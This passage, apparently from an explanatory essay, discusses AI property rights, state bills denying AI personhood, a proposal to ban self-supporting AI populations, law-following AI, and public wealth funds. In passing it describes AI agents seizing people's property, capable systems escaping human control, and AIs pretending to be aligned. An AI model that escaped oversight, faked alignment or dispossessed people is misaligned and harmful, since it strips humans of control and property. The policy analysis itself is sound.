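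The law would also have to decide which AI counts as the owner. Salib and Goldstein leave this open, though they note that copies with the same goals might act as one party if they could coordinate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for an afternoon. One earns $10,000, another causes $1 million of damage, and the company deletes both. The victim has nobody to sue if each copy is a separate owner, but if all the copies share an account, one copy's mistake can bankrupt the rest. Lawmakers could require each AI that owns property to register, as companies must, and to carry insurance, but they would still have to decide whether a retrained model owns what the earlier version earned.

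Voting would be even harder to arrange. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would win the election. It is unclear from Salib and Goldstein's model whether AIs should vote. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can own property in the United States, although many of them cannot vote. Governments rarely tax such owners so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because doing so would end the benefits of trading with them.

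### The law in late 2026

AI systems still cannot own anything. In *44*, an interview about the paper, Filan asked why reputation could not protect trade between people and AIs without a change in the law. Salib answered that reputation works best in small groups whose members often deal with one another. He added that if an AI earned cryptocurrency by trading, its developer could empty the wallet at any time, because the coins would legally belong to the developer.

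American courts have taken a similar view of creative work. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright law makes the author the first owner and a machine cannot own property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not propose a law to create that status.

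Bills in some American states would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes an Ohio bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. They could not own property, hold a leadership position in a business, marry or bear liability. By April 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*. Fox News reports that a Missouri bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, and that an Idaho measure from 2022 reserves legal personhood for humans. Since 2024, Utah law has forbidden government bodies to recognise AI systems as legal persons.

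Such laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They would also stop an AI from building up wealth in its own name, but not necessarily from controlling wealth that legally belongs to someone else. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could already set up an American company, put a program in charge of it, and then give up ownership. Other lawyers dispute this, but even if they are right, an AI could work through a human director.

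### Preventing self-supporting AI populations

Beren Millidge proposes to keep AI agents from becoming independent by forbidding AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own costs. Companies could still use an AI to organise an event or automate part of a business, but only people could pursue long-term plans of their own. Regulators might require a person to approve an AI's important decisions, or at least to be able to inspect and stop the system.

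If the rule worked, there would be no independent AI agents to take the translator's property or buy up a growing share of the world's wealth. She would still be vulnerable to the people who owned obedient AI systems, and to rising food and energy prices.

Millidge thinks the rule is feasible because companies have little to gain from AIs that pursue their own goals. Independent agents are more likely to be created by mistake or by hostile people, or to emerge as companies gradually give their systems more freedom. He cites nuclear power and genetic engineering as fields that regulation has held back. AI may be harder to restrict, since a copied model can run on rented computers anywhere. Governments would have to find agents that paid for their own servers, and every country with large data centres would have to cooperate.

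Even Millidge doubts that the rule could last forever. He expects some capable systems to escape human control eventually, and wants aligned AIs to be ready to keep them from gaining much power. In the long run, he hopes people will merge with AI and no longer be weaker than it. The rule is therefore a way to gain time, and it is uncertain whether people would want to merge with AI.

### AI systems that care about people or obey the law

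The commenter who set out the pessimistic argument under *The Problem* thought property rights would be useful until researchers solved alignment. An AI that cared about the translator would leave her flat alone even if nobody could punish it, and it might also try to keep food affordable for her. She would need AI systems that cared about people in general, because systems that cared only about their owners' wishes would make the owners more powerful.

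Researchers would have to find an alignment method that still worked on systems more capable than the people testing them, and be able to tell when an AI was only pretending to be aligned. Property law would also have to hold until then. If AIs could manage without human factories and courts in ten years but alignment took fifteen, people would have little protection for five years. Patel considers it naive to expect every future AI to love humanity enough to give it everything. His critic replied that making AIs care about what people want is obviously still worthwhile, and that governments could pursue both approaches.

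In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose the narrower goal of building AI systems that obey the law. They would train these systems to have their own motivation to comply. Salib and Goldstein contrast this with their own approach, in which AIs obey because they could otherwise lose money or freedom.

Such an AI would not steal the translator's shares, even if its owner ordered it to. This would protect her against theft by both AIs and people, as long as the AI put the law before its owner's instructions. Obedience to the law might also be easier to check than alignment with human values, because people can often tell whether an AI has broken a particular law.

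Making AIs follow the law would not protect a landowner from lawful dispossession. If the legislature taxed away 90% of the rent from her land, a law-following AI would collect the tax. The proposal therefore depends on people keeping control of the legislature. It also depends on courts being able to settle what the law requires when AIs make millions of decisions a day.

### Wider ownership

None of these proposals would give an income to people who own nothing. A government could do that by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income, as Patel suggests, or by buying shares for a public fund. Either policy would help people who had lost their wages and could not live on their savings, and might reduce the power of a few rich owners, especially if the public's shares came with votes.

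At a 4% return, a fund would need $375,000 per person to pay each of 340 million Americans $15,000 a year. The total would be almost $130 trillion, about four-fifths of what American households now own. If AI multiplied that wealth by ten and living costs stayed the same, the fund would need only 8% of it. A government that bought shares early would benefit from this growth. If it waited, it would have to tax owners who were much richer and perhaps more powerful.

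Alaska has run a small version of such a scheme since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. A public fund protects people only while they have enough political power to keep the payments coming, and only while the AI systems that collect the taxes and run the companies, or the people who command those systems, obey the government.

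Governments could instead give people shares of their own. These would be harder to take away, but people might sell them for less than they are worth. When Russia privatised state companies in the early 1990s, it gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares, and many people sold their vouchers for very little. A rule against selling would prevent this, but people could then not use their shares to pay for an emergency.

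A national fund would also do nothing for people in countries without AI companies to tax, unless richer countries shared the money. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks welfare states may pass on some of the gains. Even then, payments could rise more slowly than the price of food, so a fund would protect people better if it also owned land and power stations.
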